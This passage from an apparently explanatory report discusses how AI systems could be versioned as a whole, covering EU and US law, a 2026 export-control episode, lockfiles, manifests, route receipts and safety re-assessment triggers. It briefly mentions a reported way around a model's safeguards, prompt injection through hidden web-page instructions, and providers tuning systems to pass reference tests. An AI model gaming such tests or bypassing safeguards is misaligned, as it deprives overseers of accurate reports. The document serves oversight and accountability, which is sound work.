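| Changes planned in advance | Yes | Not listed | Not listed |
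| Changes made over its lifetime | Yes, if relevant | Not listed | Not listed |

Annex XI, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires details of the model's architecture, number of parameters, types of input and output, and license. These details could be identical for two snapshots that behave very differently. The European Commission's *Annex XII* also requires an explanation of how the model interacts with outside hardware or software. The item on software versions, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, covers only software relevant to using the model. A harness or a separate classifier could qualify, but a system prompt is harder to place because it is text the model reads, not a program in the usual sense.

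The Code of Practice fills part of the gap in Annex XI, because signatories name the publicly available versions that each set of documentation covers. Neither the code nor the annexes require a version number for the prompt or the filters of a general-purpose chatbot. Annex IV comes closest to requiring one, but it doesn't apply to most chatbots, and where it does, the duty starts no earlier than December 2027.

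### California and New York

The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), in force since January 2026, applies to developers of frontier models, meaning broadly capable models whose training took more than 10²⁶ calculations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. According to the Legislature's analysis, a developer must publish a transparency report before it releases a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version of an existing frontier model". Mayer Brown (2025) notes that the developer may also publish the report at release. The report contains basic facts such as the release date and intended uses, and developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue add summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments. A system card can serve as the report.

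SB 53 does not define "substantially modified". Large developers have to explain in a published safety framework how they decide whether a modification is substantial, so in practice each company proposes its own threshold. A company that knows its models well may choose a better test than a legislature would, but two companies could make the same change and disagree about whether they have to publish a report.

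The legal meaning of "model" is not fully settled. SB 53 defines an AI model as an "engineered or machine-based system" that infers from its input how to generate outputs, much like the EU's definition of an AI system. A lawyer could argue that this definition includes the prompt and filters. A narrower reading is probably better, because a frontier model is a kind of foundation model, and SB 53 defines foundation models by their training data, generality and adaptability.

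California already had a law with a clearer unit. It requires developers to publish documentation about their training data when they release or substantially modify a generative AI "system or service". The law defines a substantial modification as an update that materially changes functionality or performance, including through retraining. Legislators did not use a similar definition in SB 53.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act has almost the same trigger. The governor signed the original in December 2025 on the condition that lawmakers amend it, then signed a version much closer to SB 53 on March 27, 2026, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). It takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. New York also leaves large developers to explain when a model is "substantially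 modified enough" for a new report, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

Both laws leave out much of what lies between a model and its users. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that a company that only builds applications on someone else's model is not a frontier developer. It can rewrite its system prompt without having to publish a transparency report. Davis Polk points out that under RAISE, harm that a model causes together with other software counts towards catastrophic risk only if the model materially contributed.

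The large developers' duty to follow their own frameworks is the one duty that covers more than the weights. The frameworks must cover the measures that reduce catastrophic risks and whether those measures are adequate for deployment. If a company's framework commits it to using a certain filter, weakening that filter could violate the law even though it doesn't produce a substantially modified model.

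### Five changes under each law

The comparison below assumes that the developer has signed the EU's code and that the model has systemic risk and exceeds the American threshold. The system in the high-risk column is a hiring tool built on that model.

| Change | EU, general-purpose model | EU, high-risk system (from December 2027) | California, and New York from January 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New system prompt | Same model; new Model Report if the case for safety materially weakens | **Unclear:** depends on the prompt's effects and on what the provider planned | Probably no new report, but the text has no definition |
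| Loosened filter | Same model; new Model Report, normally before release, if the case for safety materially weakens | New assessment if unplanned and it affects compliance; **threshold unclear** | **Unclear;** may violate the developer's own framework |
| Different fallback model | No new model; **unclear** whose Model Report should cover the combination | **Unclear** unless the provider planned the swap | Probably no new report if the developer has already deployed both models |
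| New tool | Same model; the code gives tools as an example of a change that can require an update | New assessment if unplanned and it affects compliance or purpose; **threshold unclear** | **Unclear** |
| Further training | Same model if the original provider does it; probably a new provider if another company uses over a third of the original computation | None if planned; otherwise depends on the effects | New report if "substantial"; **threshold unclear** |

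Four of the five changes leave every model's weights unchanged. All four might require a new report in California or New York if a "version of an existing frontier model" means whatever the developer makes available to the public under that name, but none of them can if it means a version of the model's weights. A new tool is perhaps the strongest case for the broader reading, because it can let a model do things it couldn't before, such as run code or make payments.

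In the high-risk column, the answers depend mostly on a change's effects. Schnurr's list of changes that can alter a system's risks includes new tools, reconfigured filters and system prompts that "unlock new capabilities". A prompt that only corrects the spelling of the retailer's name would not meet that description. But Cartagena and Teixeira's experiments showed that adding a few sentences can have large and unexpected effects. The provider may therefore have to test a new prompt to determine its legal category.

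The fallback is hard to fit into the model rules because they apply to one model at a time. Since June, Anthropic has replaced Claude Opus 4.8 with Claude Opus 5 as the fallback for biology requests blocked on Fable 5. Each model can be fully documented without anyone having assessed how often the product switches between them or what happens when it does. Those are facts about the chatbot as a system, and a chatbot with no high-risk purpose has no conformity assessment to record them. The code's reference to how a model is built into systems might cover the switch, but it's unclear whether the change of fallback belongs in the report on Fable 5, Opus 5 or both.

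Whether a change affects a safety report depends on the kind of harm it could cause, as well as on the unit the report covers. SB 53 defines catastrophic risk in terms of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes over $1 billion in damage. The main risks in the EU's code are weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and large-scale manipulation. If Anthropic deleted the instructions that help Fable 5 respond well to people at risk of self-harm, that could be the most harmful change of the year for claude.ai users, but it would be unlikely to affect a report on any of those risks.

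### The export-control directive of June 2026

In a letter dated June 12, 2026, three days after the release of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain a license before giving any foreign national access to either model. The order covered foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* quotes the letter as referring to "Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Model and Claude Fable 5 Model". News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties.

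According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), everybody lost access because the directive took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to check users' nationalities. Its other models stayed available.

The June 12 letter therefore named the two configurations separately but gave them the same restriction. This is odd if the government was concerned, as Anthropic describes, about a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Mythos 5 didn't have those classifiers, so nobody needed a way around them, and only vetted partners could use it. If the concern was what the weights could do, it made sense to restrict both. But Anthropic found that several weaker models, such as Claude Opus 4.8, could identify the same software flaws, and that even Claude Haiku 4.5 could produce the one demonstration of how to exploit a flaw.

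Two weeks later, the government did distinguish between them. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes a letter of June 26 that lifted the license requirement for Mythos 5 for a list of approved organizations. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the letter contained no exemption for Fable 5. For several days, some organizations could use Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, while no one could use Fable 5. This is hard to justify if the unit is the configuration alone, but easier if the unit includes the users, since the government knew who would have Mythos 5.

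The government lifted the controls on both models on June 30. By then Anthropic had trained a classifier that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, though it also raised more false alarms in ordinary coding. Government researchers had tested the old and new safeguards. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* adds that Anthropic had agreed to security commitments. The order named two models, but both products used the same underlying model, and the order ended after Anthropic changed a filter and made these commitments.

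It is also unclear what the government was legally controlling. Mayer Brown writes that this would be the first time the Commerce Department had treated a model itself, rather than its weights or source code, as controlled technology. The department also treated remote access through an API as an export, although its advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 had taken the opposite view of cloud software. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on June 23, arguing that the order exceeded the government's authority.

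The Harvard Law Review essay similarly argues that a user gets an answer to a prompt but never receives the weights, the architecture or the code. Export rules have not treated merely potential access as a release, so the essay is unconvinced by a reply the government might make, that people can use large numbers of answers to train a copy. Giving employees direct access to the weights probably does release technology. If the law can control only the weights, then Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are a single item, and a license for one name would cover the other.

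## How could a whole system be given a version?

A provider could give a system a version by listing the exact version of every part in a manifest and shortening that list to one identifier. Programmers have done much the same with ordinary software for years. For an AI product, creating the identifier is easier than deciding what belongs in the manifest, keeping it accurate as the product changes, and convincing outsiders that the product matches it.

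### What a lockfile does

Most programs use libraries that other people wrote, and those libraries use further libraries. A developer may require only "version 2 or later" of a library, so two people who install the same program a month apart can end up with different code. A lockfile prevents this. The installer picks an exact version of each library, records it in the lockfile and uses the same versions for every later installation. It also records a hash of each library, a short code calculated from the library's contents. Changing even one character produces a different hash, so the installer can detect a substitution and stop.

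In *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems*, Cesarano and Monperrus (2026) call for a lockfile that records the exact version of every part of an AI system, from the model and prompts to the filters. They chose 48 open-source projects that could together make up such a system, and these depend on 11,508 packages. Ordinary lockfiles can already list packages, so size is not the main obstacle.

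The harder problem is that the parts depend on each other's behavior, and no file declares these dependencies. A system prompt may assume that the model answers in a certain format. An embedding model turns passages of text into numbers so that the system can compare them, and a search index works only with the embedding model that built it. If someone replaces that model without rebuilding the index, the search still returns documents, but less relevant ones. When two parts are incompatible, ordinary software often fails with an error message, but an AI system tends to keep giving plausible answers, as Claude Code did after Anthropic added a word limit to its prompt.

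Cesarano and Monperrus want the lockfile to specify which parts belong together, so that a tool can reject a bad combination. This would work well for the index and its embedding model, because the rule for matching them is exact. It would help less with a prompt, since nobody could have written down in advance that a 100-word limit would make Claude worse at coding. Somebody has to test such combinations, and the lockfile can only record which ones passed.

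Some developers have already built lockfiles for parts of AI systems. *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents* (2026) describes one for the prompts and definitions of coding agents. The software recalculates the hash of everything it fetches and stops if any hash doesn't match. *Agyn* (2026) presents an open-source platform that keeps an agent's model, prompt, tools and harness together as code, so a team can review and undo changes. Researchers also lock their experiments. The formal run of *SlowLab* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, could not start unless the hashes of 167 files matched. A later audit confirmed that the planned model and provider had handled all 21,134 model calls.

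These lockfiles work because one team controls most of the parts. A team that runs a model on its own machines can hash the weights too, and the lock for *AGIBenchmark* (2026) includes such hashes. A customer who reaches a model through an API can only record its name. According to Cesarano and Monperrus, enforcing a pin requires either a neutral registry whose past entries cannot be changed or a local copy, and companies that keep their weights secret usually allow neither. If the provider changes or withdraws its part, the customer can roll back only their own prompts and filters. Cesarano and Monperrus suggest contracts in which the provider commits to a cryptographically fixed state of what it serves. Today's promises about snapshots fix the weights but not the classifiers.

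### A manifest for an invented assistant

Suppose that a company runs an assistant called Heron and writes this manifest for its web app:

| Field | Entry | What the company hashes |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Heron Large, October 6 snapshot | The model file |
| System prompt | Prompt 41 | The text, before the app fills in the date and the user's name |
| Effort | Medium | The setting |
| Harness | Web harness 3.8 | The program code |
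| Tools | Web search 12, outside weather service | The descriptions that the model reads, and the code of the company's own tools |
| Classifiers | Cyber 7, biology 4 | The detectors' weights and thresholds |
| Router | Rules 19 | The rules and any trained weights |
| Fallback | Heron Small, August 3 snapshot | The second model's file |

The company calculates a hash for each row, h₁ to h₈, and then a hash of the eight results:

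ID = H(h₁, h₂, …, h₈)

With the widely used SHA-256 method, the ID has 64 characters however large the model is. The app might show only the first few, as in "Heron 5 (9f3c71)". The company has to write the rows in the same order and format every time, or one configuration would get several IDs. *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (2026) reports a test of a program that writes a lockfile listing the add-on skills of AI agents. The program sorts the entries first, and it produced identical files on repeated runs for all 10 configurations tested.

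A new ID shows that something has changed, and comparing the eight rows shows which part. If the company completely undoes a change, the old ID comes back, which would not happen with a number that only goes up. When OpenAI withdrew its flattering version of GPT-4o in April 2025, the return of the old ID could have confirmed to users that the old weights and prompt were both back.

The three changes that made Claude Code worse in spring 2026 would each have altered a different row:

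| Change | Field | Reversed or fixed |
|---|---|---|
| March 4: lower default effort | Effort | April 7 |
| March 26: clearing of old reasoning | Harness | April 10 |
| April 16: word limit | System prompt | April 20 |

These changes and their reversals alone would have changed the ID six times for a user on the default settings and four times for a user who had manually set effort to high. The sixth change, the removal of the word limit, would have restored the ID from just before April 16. Someone who noticed a decline in late March could have pointed to two dated changes, though the IDs alone would not have shown that the product was getting worse. The unchanged weights would also have been evidence against the theory that Anthropic had secretly swapped the model. Employees looking for the bug could have seen that their harness had a different hash from the customers'.

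The manifest would have been less useful for finding the cause. The harness row changes with every software release, so the faulty release would have looked like any other.

A manifest also misses anything that has no row. Heron's manifest has no row for the software and chips that run the model, and these caused Anthropic's problems in the summer of 2025. Adding one would catch some such faults, like a changed server setting, but not requests that go to the wrong servers, because a manifest describes what the company meant to run.

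The weather service poses a different problem because another company runs it. Heron's maker can hash the description that the model reads, but the weather company can change its software at any time. Cesarano and Monperrus would let a lockfile record some parts as fixed files and others as snapshots from a point in time. For the weather service, Heron could store the time of each call and a hash of the forecast. Heron's maker could then check whether two conflicting answers started from different forecasts, though the service itself would be no more stable.

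### Ninety-six configurations at once

Suppose that Heron runs on four surfaces, each with its own harness, and offers three effort levels. The company is also halfway through introducing a new prompt, a new classifier and a new fallback model, so the old and new versions of each are in use. With one set of weights, the number of configurations is

4 × 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 96

Nobody has to follow all 96 versions, because a computer calculates the IDs and people only need to compare two of them, such as today's and last week's. Programmers already work this way. Git, the most common tool for managing code, gives every saved change its own hash, while the public sees a release number such as 3.8.

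Testing 96 configurations takes more work than naming them. The company could instead test a smaller set in which every pair of settings occurs together at least once, a method known as pairwise testing. For Heron, 12 configurations are enough. Testing them could reveal that the new prompt works badly at low effort, but might miss a fault that appears only when three particular settings are combined. Because idle time isn't a setting, the tests would also miss a fault like Claude Code's caching bug unless the testers thought of leaving a session idle.

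Experiments increase the count much faster. If the company runs ten independent experiments, each changing something for half of the users, every configuration has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 variants, or 98,304 in all. Two people who open the app at the same moment may then be using different versions of Heron, so the company can't announce a single current version on a web page and would have to send the ID with each answer.

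### A receipt for each answer

Schmalbach (2026), in *Model Routing as a Trust Problem*, proposes attaching a "route receipt" to every answer, which records the path that the request took. Unlike a model card, a receipt describes a single event. The proposed format has ten required fields and several optional ones:

| Field | Required | What someone can check |
|---|---|---|
| Format version, receipt ID, request ID, time | Yes | Which answer the receipt belongs to |
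| Type of model name | Yes | Whether the name was fixed, a moving alias or a router |
| Fallback | Yes | Whether another model took over, and why |
| Safety | Yes | Whether a safeguard blocked, masked or rewrote something |
| Region | Yes | Whether the request stayed within a promised area |
| Completion | Yes | Whether the answer is whole or was cut off |
| Redactions | Yes | Which details the provider has hidden, and why |
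| Requested and actual model | No | Whether the expected model answered |
| Service tier | No | Whether a customer who paid for priority got it |
| Effort | No | What level the request asked for, and whether the budget ran out |
| Tools | No | Which tools the system used, and how often |
| Context | No | Whether the system shortened the input |
| Provider chain | No | Which companies handled the request |
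| Retention | No | What kind of record-keeping applies |

Schmalbach illustrates this with a fictional company whose product summarizes contracts. A customer complains that a summary left out an important exception. The receipt shows that the request had priority service, that no fallback occurred and that the system did not shorten the input. But the company tested a model version from March 2, and the alias now points to one from April 18. This gives the engineers a short list of things to try, starting with the same contract on the old version, though it doesn't prove that the new version caused the mistake.

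A valid receipt can omit the name of the model that answered, even though many people would look for it first. Providers can also enter "unknown" or "redacted" for several required fields. The format has no field for the version of the system prompt, the harness or the classifiers, although providers may add their own fields.

Because of these gaps, a receipt in this format would not have shown Claude Code's new word limit. It might not have shown the lower effort level either, because the format allows "provider_default" as an entry for effort, and that entry would have been the same before and after March 4. The missing reasoning might have appeared under "context" if Anthropic had counted it as shortened input. Cesarano and Monperrus propose something closer to a manifest, in which the system tags each response with the versions of the model, prompt, search index and filters, along with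 settings such as temperature. Heron's maker could combine the two ideas by adding the manifest's ID to Schmalbach's receipt.

In April 2026, Schmalbach reviewed the documentation of eight platforms and serving tools, including those of OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon and Google. All documented some part of such a receipt, such as the service tier or the model that a router had chosen, but none provided a complete record that a customer could keep with the answer. Anthropic's record of fallbacks from Claude Fable 5, released after the survey, provides a larger part of such a receipt. Schmalbach has not measured how often aliases move or fallbacks happen, so it is hard to say how often a receipt would show something unexpected.

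Most users will never open a receipt. Schmalbach suggests showing them at most a short label, such as "fallback used", while giving developers the fields they need for debugging and auditors the fullest version of the receipt.

### Keeping the contents secret

Providers often treat prompts and classifiers as trade secrets, but they can publish a hash of each one without revealing its contents. Outsiders can then see that the prompt changed on a certain day without seeing its text.

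A plain hash can still reveal more than the provider intends. Heron has only three effort levels, so anyone can hash all three and see which one matches. Nobody could guess a 20,000-word prompt, but someone with a leaked copy could hash it to check whether it was genuine. Such a check would have helped Patsakis and colleagues, who could not verify the leaked prompts they studied, but a secretive provider would want to prevent it.

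The usual remedy is a salt, a secret piece of random text that the provider adds before calculating the hash. Without the salt, outsiders can't test their guesses. The provider should keep the same salt from one version to the next, or an unchanged prompt would look new. Researchers use a similar technique to commit to a choice without revealing it. In *AGIBenchmark*, a secret salt determined which of two hidden versions of a task each run received. The lock recorded only the salt's hash, and the software blocked any formal run with a different salt.

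Version records might also help attackers, for instance by showing when a new classifier goes live. This risk seems small, since an attacker can already find out by retrying a request that used to work. Detailed explanations of why a classifier blocked a request are more dangerous, because they help an attacker find wording that gets through. Schmalbach would therefore give developers only a broad reason for a safety intervention and hide thresholds and filter rules from them. A provider that is still worried could publish classifier changes a few days late.

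A hash does not prove that the servers are running what the manifest lists. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined nine companies that offer their own models through an API. Seven published numerical safety results, but none gave outsiders a way to confirm that the system behind the API was the one tested. Anthropic came closest by naming the snapshot it had tested, but the model name in an API response is still the provider's own unverified claim.

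Abraham and Bucknall point to Replicate, a service that hosts models, as evidence that providers could do better. Replicate identifies each deployment by a hash of its contents and keeps old versions available, so a tester can return to exactly the same version. This is good evidence that the method works for a packaged model, but weaker evidence that it would work for a product like Claude or ChatGPT, whose prompts, classifiers and models may change on different days.

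An auditor with access to the servers could fill some of the gap by reading the prompt, recalculating the hashes and comparing them with the manifest. If only auditors saw the manifest, the provider would keep its secrets, but users could not notice a change between audits. If the provider also published salted hashes, users could see that something had changed, and the provider could not later show the auditor a different prompt for that day, because that prompt's hash would not match the published one. The provider could still have run something else on the servers that day, so the auditor would also need reliable logs or unannounced checks.

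### Bills of materials and system cards

Many companies already keep a software bill of materials, a list of the components in a program. When someone discovers a flaw in a library, the list shows which products use that library. An AI bill of materials adds models and datasets. The two main formats are SPDX, from the Linux Foundation, and CycloneDX, from the security organization OWASP.

SPDX 3.0 added its AI and dataset fields in April 2024. *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (Rajbahadur, Gallaba and colleagues, 2025) describes how a group that drew 92 participants considered 103 possible fields and kept 36. These include the type of model, how it was trained, where the data came from, known biases and licenses, but they cover little of the configuration. Before the release, the team asked ten practitioners what the format should record. It could accommodate everything they suggested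 except fields for configuration and deployment, which the group had deliberately left for a later version because they were hard to capture.

In January, SPDX (2026) released a test version of 3.1, which extends the format to services and operations. Ecma International's *CycloneDX Bill of materials specification* (2025) is the second edition of the rival format's formal standard. Unlike a manifest alone, the planned CycloneDX 2.0 will distinguish between an agent's declared behavior, such as which tools it may call, and its observed behavior.

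In May 2026, the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) also published about 50 "minimum elements" for an AI bill of materials, which lists a system's contents. They include a version number for the whole system, the time of its latest update, and a hash of each model. No element specifically covers the system prompt, the effort setting or the router, and filters appear only as an example of a security control. The guidance gives no method for deciding when a system needs a new version number. If the producer has not assigned one, whoever compiles the list enters "unknown".

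Adoption of AI bills of materials is still at an early stage. *AIBoMGen* (2026) attributes this to limited awareness, immature tools and the work of keeping the lists up to date. In one company's trial of the SPDX fields, automatic methods could fill in only 40% of them for models from other suppliers. Friedman and Leiserson (2026), in *Driving AI Transparency*, report that several companies sell tools for making the lists and that at least two major contractors say they use them internally, but find no broad agreement on the minimum contents. They criticize the G7 list because its "minimum" elements are voluntary and some, such as security controls, are too open-ended for different companies to fill in consistently.

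The software company Red Hat has introduced an "AI system card" that covers more of the finished product. It describes the system's architecture, its models, the data behind them, and the intended scope of its security and safety measures. It also links to a list of the security and safety problems that Red Hat has fixed, with dates, whereas Anthropic's and OpenAI's system cards focus on tests before a release. Red Hat began with a card for Ask Red Hat, a chatbot for its subscribers, and hopes that deployment software will eventually write and read such cards automatically.

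A list of fixes leaves out other kinds of change. For example, if Red Hat shortened the chatbot's answers to save money, that might not count as a security or safety fix. Readers would also need to know which version of the chatbot each fix applied to, so a manifest ID beside each entry would make the card more useful.

### Identifying one conversation

Two conversations with the same manifest can still go very differently, for instance because the system read a web page with hidden malicious instructions in one of them. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) therefore proposes an ID for each instance of a system, roughly one chat session with one user. The paper compares this ID to the tail number of a particular Boeing 747, which people can use to look up that aircraft's maintenance and incident history as well as information about all 747s.

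The ID consists of a unique identifier and any other useful information, such as the system card, the system prompt or earlier incidents. If Heron books a hotel room, the hotel could use the ID to see which system it is dealing with and whom to contact if something goes wrong. Some details would be visible only to certain people. For example, a government investigator could learn the user's identity, but the hotel might not.

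An instance ID helps an investigator find the conversation that went wrong. It can't replace a version, though, because it identifies what was running only if it includes or links to a manifest. The ID also has to be hard to forge, since an attacker could alter it in transit, invent one in the company's name, or copy a genuine one onto a different system. Digital signatures help against altered and invented IDs, but dealing with copied ones requires a reliable link between the ID and the system's messages.

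Chan and colleagues recommended only limited experiments with IDs, mainly where AI systems make payments or contact people, and thought services should still accept systems without them. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) suggests that businesses that deal with agents could create demand for IDs as agents take on more complex work. A hotel that receives thousands of automated bookings has a reason to ask which system is making them.

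### Numbers that follow behavior

Another approach is to raise the version number only when tests show that the system behaves differently. Correcting a comma in the prompt would leave Heron at version 5, while an edit that made it refuse more requests would make it version 6. The 96 configurations might then share two or three numbers. A version number of this kind is closer to what most users want to know than a hash that changes with every edit.

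Ordinary software uses a similar convention called semantic versioning, in which the first part of the number rises when an update may break programs that rely on the old version. Developers can often tell from the code whether it will. Cesarano and Monperrus point out that model versions don't indicate compatibility in this way, because an update can work well for one kind of input and badly for another. An edit that improves Heron's travel advice might make its recipes worse, and a single version number can't show both effects.

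The number also depends on the tests used to assign it. Anthropic's first tests of the word limit found no problem, so Claude Code would have kept its old number on April 16. Small changes can also add up. Suppose Heron gets a new number whenever a test score changes by at least 2 points from the previous configuration. Ten edits that each lower the score by 1.5 points would lower it by 15 points in total, and Heron would keep the same number. The company can prevent this by comparing each configuration with the last one that received a new number.

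An unchanged hash means that the listed parts are the same, provided that the company is honest about what it runs, whereas an unchanged behavioral number means that the company looked for a difference and did not find one. Heron could show both. A user who saw a new hash with the old number would then know that the company had changed something and considered the effect negligible. Outsiders could test that judgment, but Abraham and Bucknall found that six of the nine companies have terms that restrict benchmarking or could discourage it.

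## When should a change trigger a new safety assessment?

A new manifest ID shows that a system has changed, but somebody still has to decide whether the old safety results apply to it. Repeating the full assessment after every edit would take too much work, since Anthropic's main alignment audit of Mythos 5 alone took about 2,900 investigations. But if a company never repeats the tests, its published results will eventually describe a system that nobody uses. It can avoid both problems by deciding in advance which events require new tests and how many tests each one requires.

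### Components, behavior and assumptions

Three kinds of event can serve as triggers: a component changes, measured behavior changes, or an assumption in the safety argument stops being true.

The component trigger is the simplest because it needs only a list of parts. Badagi, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assurance*, recommend an automatic evaluation after every change to the code, the model or the prompt. Anthropic's promise to test each edit to Claude Code's system prompt is a rule of this kind. The tests can run before users get the change. But correcting a comma triggers the same response as deleting a classifier, so the standard response has to take little time and effort. The trigger also fails when another company changes a part without saying so.

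With a behavior trigger, the company investigates whenever test results change by more than a set amount, whatever the cause. A changed comma that doesn't affect the results won't prompt an investigation, while a server fault that nobody knew about can. But the trigger covers only what the tests measure, and Anthropic's first tests of the word limit in Claude Code measured the wrong things.

The assumptions behind a safety assessment can fail even when nobody has changed the product. A company might judge an assistant safe on the assumption that a certain classifier screens every request, that the assistant can't make payments, or that breaking its safeguards takes an expert several days. Someone might then publish a jailbreak that works in a minute, or nurses might start asking a general chatbot about doses. Neither event changes the manifest or the scores on the usual tests. A company can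 use a failed assumption as a trigger only if it has written its assumptions down, as it would in a safety case.

For an assistant like the invented Heron, the triggers might work as follows:

| Event | Trigger | Reasonable response |
|---|---|---|
| Someone corrects a comma in the system prompt | Component | Log it and run the automatic tests |
| The company retrains the biology classifier | Component | Repeat the tests of that safeguard, including attacks on it |
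| Refusals rise by 4 points with no known edit | Behavior | Find the cause, then repeat the affected tests |
| Heron gains a payment tool | Component and assumption | Assess everything Heron can do with money |
| A researcher publishes a new jailbreak | Assumption | Test the safeguards against it and its variants |

Abraham and Bucknall propose a similar scheme to replace vague legal phrases such as "material change". The provider would publish a log entry within a fixed time after changing any component, including prompts, classifiers and routing. If behavior drifted past a threshold on a large set of prompts, the provider would also update its documentation. It would fully re-evaluate the system if capability or refusals shifted by a large amount, or if a new dangerous capability appeared. The scheme covers only changes to the system, so a new jailbreak against an unchanged product would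 not trigger any of these steps.

Abraham and Bucknall leave open how large each threshold should be. They also warn that providers could tune a system to the reference tests while its behavior changes in ways those tests don't measure. Changing the tests regularly, or letting qualified outsiders keep some of them secret, would reduce this problem but not eliminate it. Even the log entries would be new for most companies, since only two of the nine providers in their sample flagged safety-relevant changes in their release notes.

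Companies that build on someone else's model need their own triggers, because the provider can't test every customer's requirements. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) suggests that each customer write a "production contract" with measurable limits. For a coding assistant, it might require that more than 95% of database code pass its tests, that all structured output be valid, and that no code violate security rules. If a new model misses any limit, a person reviews it before the company adopts it.

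Chishti and colleagues tried the approach with 25 prompts on seven Claude models. Database and authentication code kept working well across models, but structured output often broke: one model wrote JavaScript instead of Python, and another wrapped its answers in extra data. A single average score would have obscured this difference. They also saw a database function from Claude Sonnet 4 pass every test one day and fail one the next, and suspected a silent change to the infrastructure. With three to five runs per prompt, chance is at least as likely an explanation. The method is also limited in practice, because a customer can postpone moving to a new model name but has no earlier version to stay on if the provider changes what runs behind the old name.

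### Measuring how much has changed

A behavior trigger needs a number. Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, offer a simple one, the drift between consecutive versions t and t+1 of a system:

D = P(g_t(x) ≠ g_{t+1}(x))

Here g_t(x) is the type of outcome that version t produces for request x, such as answering, declining, passing the request to a person or authorizing an action. D is the share of requests for which the type differs between the two versions. Suppose a company sends 1,000 requests to both versions. If the new version declines 30 that the old one answered, and answers 10 that the old one declined, D is 4%. The company can then read those 40 requests to see whether the changes are a problem, since the new version may be right in all of them.

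Abbas and colleagues would estimate D on a fixed regression set, and they also want each update tested on a fresh set of requests unlike the old ones. They would add a score for correctness, because D cannot detect a change in the content of an answer. If the old version gives the correct dose of a medicine and the new one gives ten times as much, both count as "answered" and D stays at zero.

D also needs a baseline, because outputs are partly random. If an unchanged system declines a borderline request half the time, two runs will give different results for it half the time. A company can measure this baseline by running the old version twice and comparing the outputs.

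Scoring each task as a success or failure takes content into account again. Suppose the old version of Heron completes 80% of a fixed set of tasks. On 5% of all tasks, the new version fails where the old one succeeded, and on another 2% it succeeds where the old one failed. The result differs on 7% of tasks, but the score falls by only 3 points, to 77%. If as many tasks had improved as worsened, the score would not have changed.

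How many tasks would the company need to detect that fall? A common standard is an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size (the test's power) and a 5% chance of reporting a difference, in either direction, when there is none. If each version gets its own random sample of tasks, the number per version is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · (0.80 · 0.20 + 0.77 · 0.23) / 0.03² ≈ 2,940

If both versions attempt the same tasks, the number is

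n = (1.96 · √0.07 + 0.84 · √(0.07 − 0.03²))² / 0.03² ≈ 610

Testing both versions on the same tasks cuts the total from about 5,880 runs to 1,220. With separate samples, one version may happen to get easier tasks, and the test has to allow for that. With shared tasks, the test can ignore the 93% on which the versions agree and compare the roughly 30 tasks where results got worse with the roughly 12 where they got better.

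Random flips reduce this advantage. In Liu and Han's experiments, rerunning an unchanged coding agent reversed the outcome on about 13% of the hardest tasks. If chance raised the share of differing outcomes in Heron's case from 7% to 20%, and the fall was still 3 points, the company would need about 1,740 shared tasks.

Running more tests raises the chance of a false alarm. A company that checks 20 independent measures after each edit, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm even if the edit did nothing. If staff see an alarm after most edits, they will stop reading the alarms. Stricter thresholds reduce false alarms, but each test then needs more tasks to catch a real decline of the same size. Chishti and colleagues list the choice of threshold, the number of runs and the cost of continuous testing among their open problems.

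### Rare and severe harms

These sample sizes work for common failures. Suppose a system does something very dangerous in 1 of every 100,000 requests. A test of 610 ordinary tasks would have a more than 99% chance of containing no example of it. The company would need about 2.4 million requests per version to detect a doubling of that rate by the same standard as before.

After n independent tests without a failure, the true failure rate could still plausibly be as high as about 3/n. For example, if 100 tests find no security violations, the real rate could be about 3%, even if a customer's contract allows none.

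Averages can also hide a severe harm that the tests do find, because thousands of harmless successes outweigh it. Abbas and colleagues therefore keep severe harms out of the overall score and set a maximum probability for each one, however useful the system is. They also want the limit to hold for each affected group as well as for users in general. This stops a company from offsetting a severe harm with convenience, but it doesn't make the harm easier to measure.

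Testers have to make such rare harms more common in the test than they are in ordinary use. They can write requests in the dangerous areas, attack the safeguards, or check a control directly, for example by confirming that the payment tool does not act without the user's approval. For these harms, a company should not wait for a change in measured behavior to trigger a new assessment. If it removes a classifier that blocks help with weapons, it needs new tests of that danger even if every score on the regression set stays the same.

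### Change plans for medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a formal way to avoid reassessing every update to an AI-enabled medical device. Under a predetermined change control plan (PCCP), it authorizes certain future changes together with the device itself. Ropes & Gray's *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2024) explains that the manufacturer can then make those changes without a new marketing application. The current guidance is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025).

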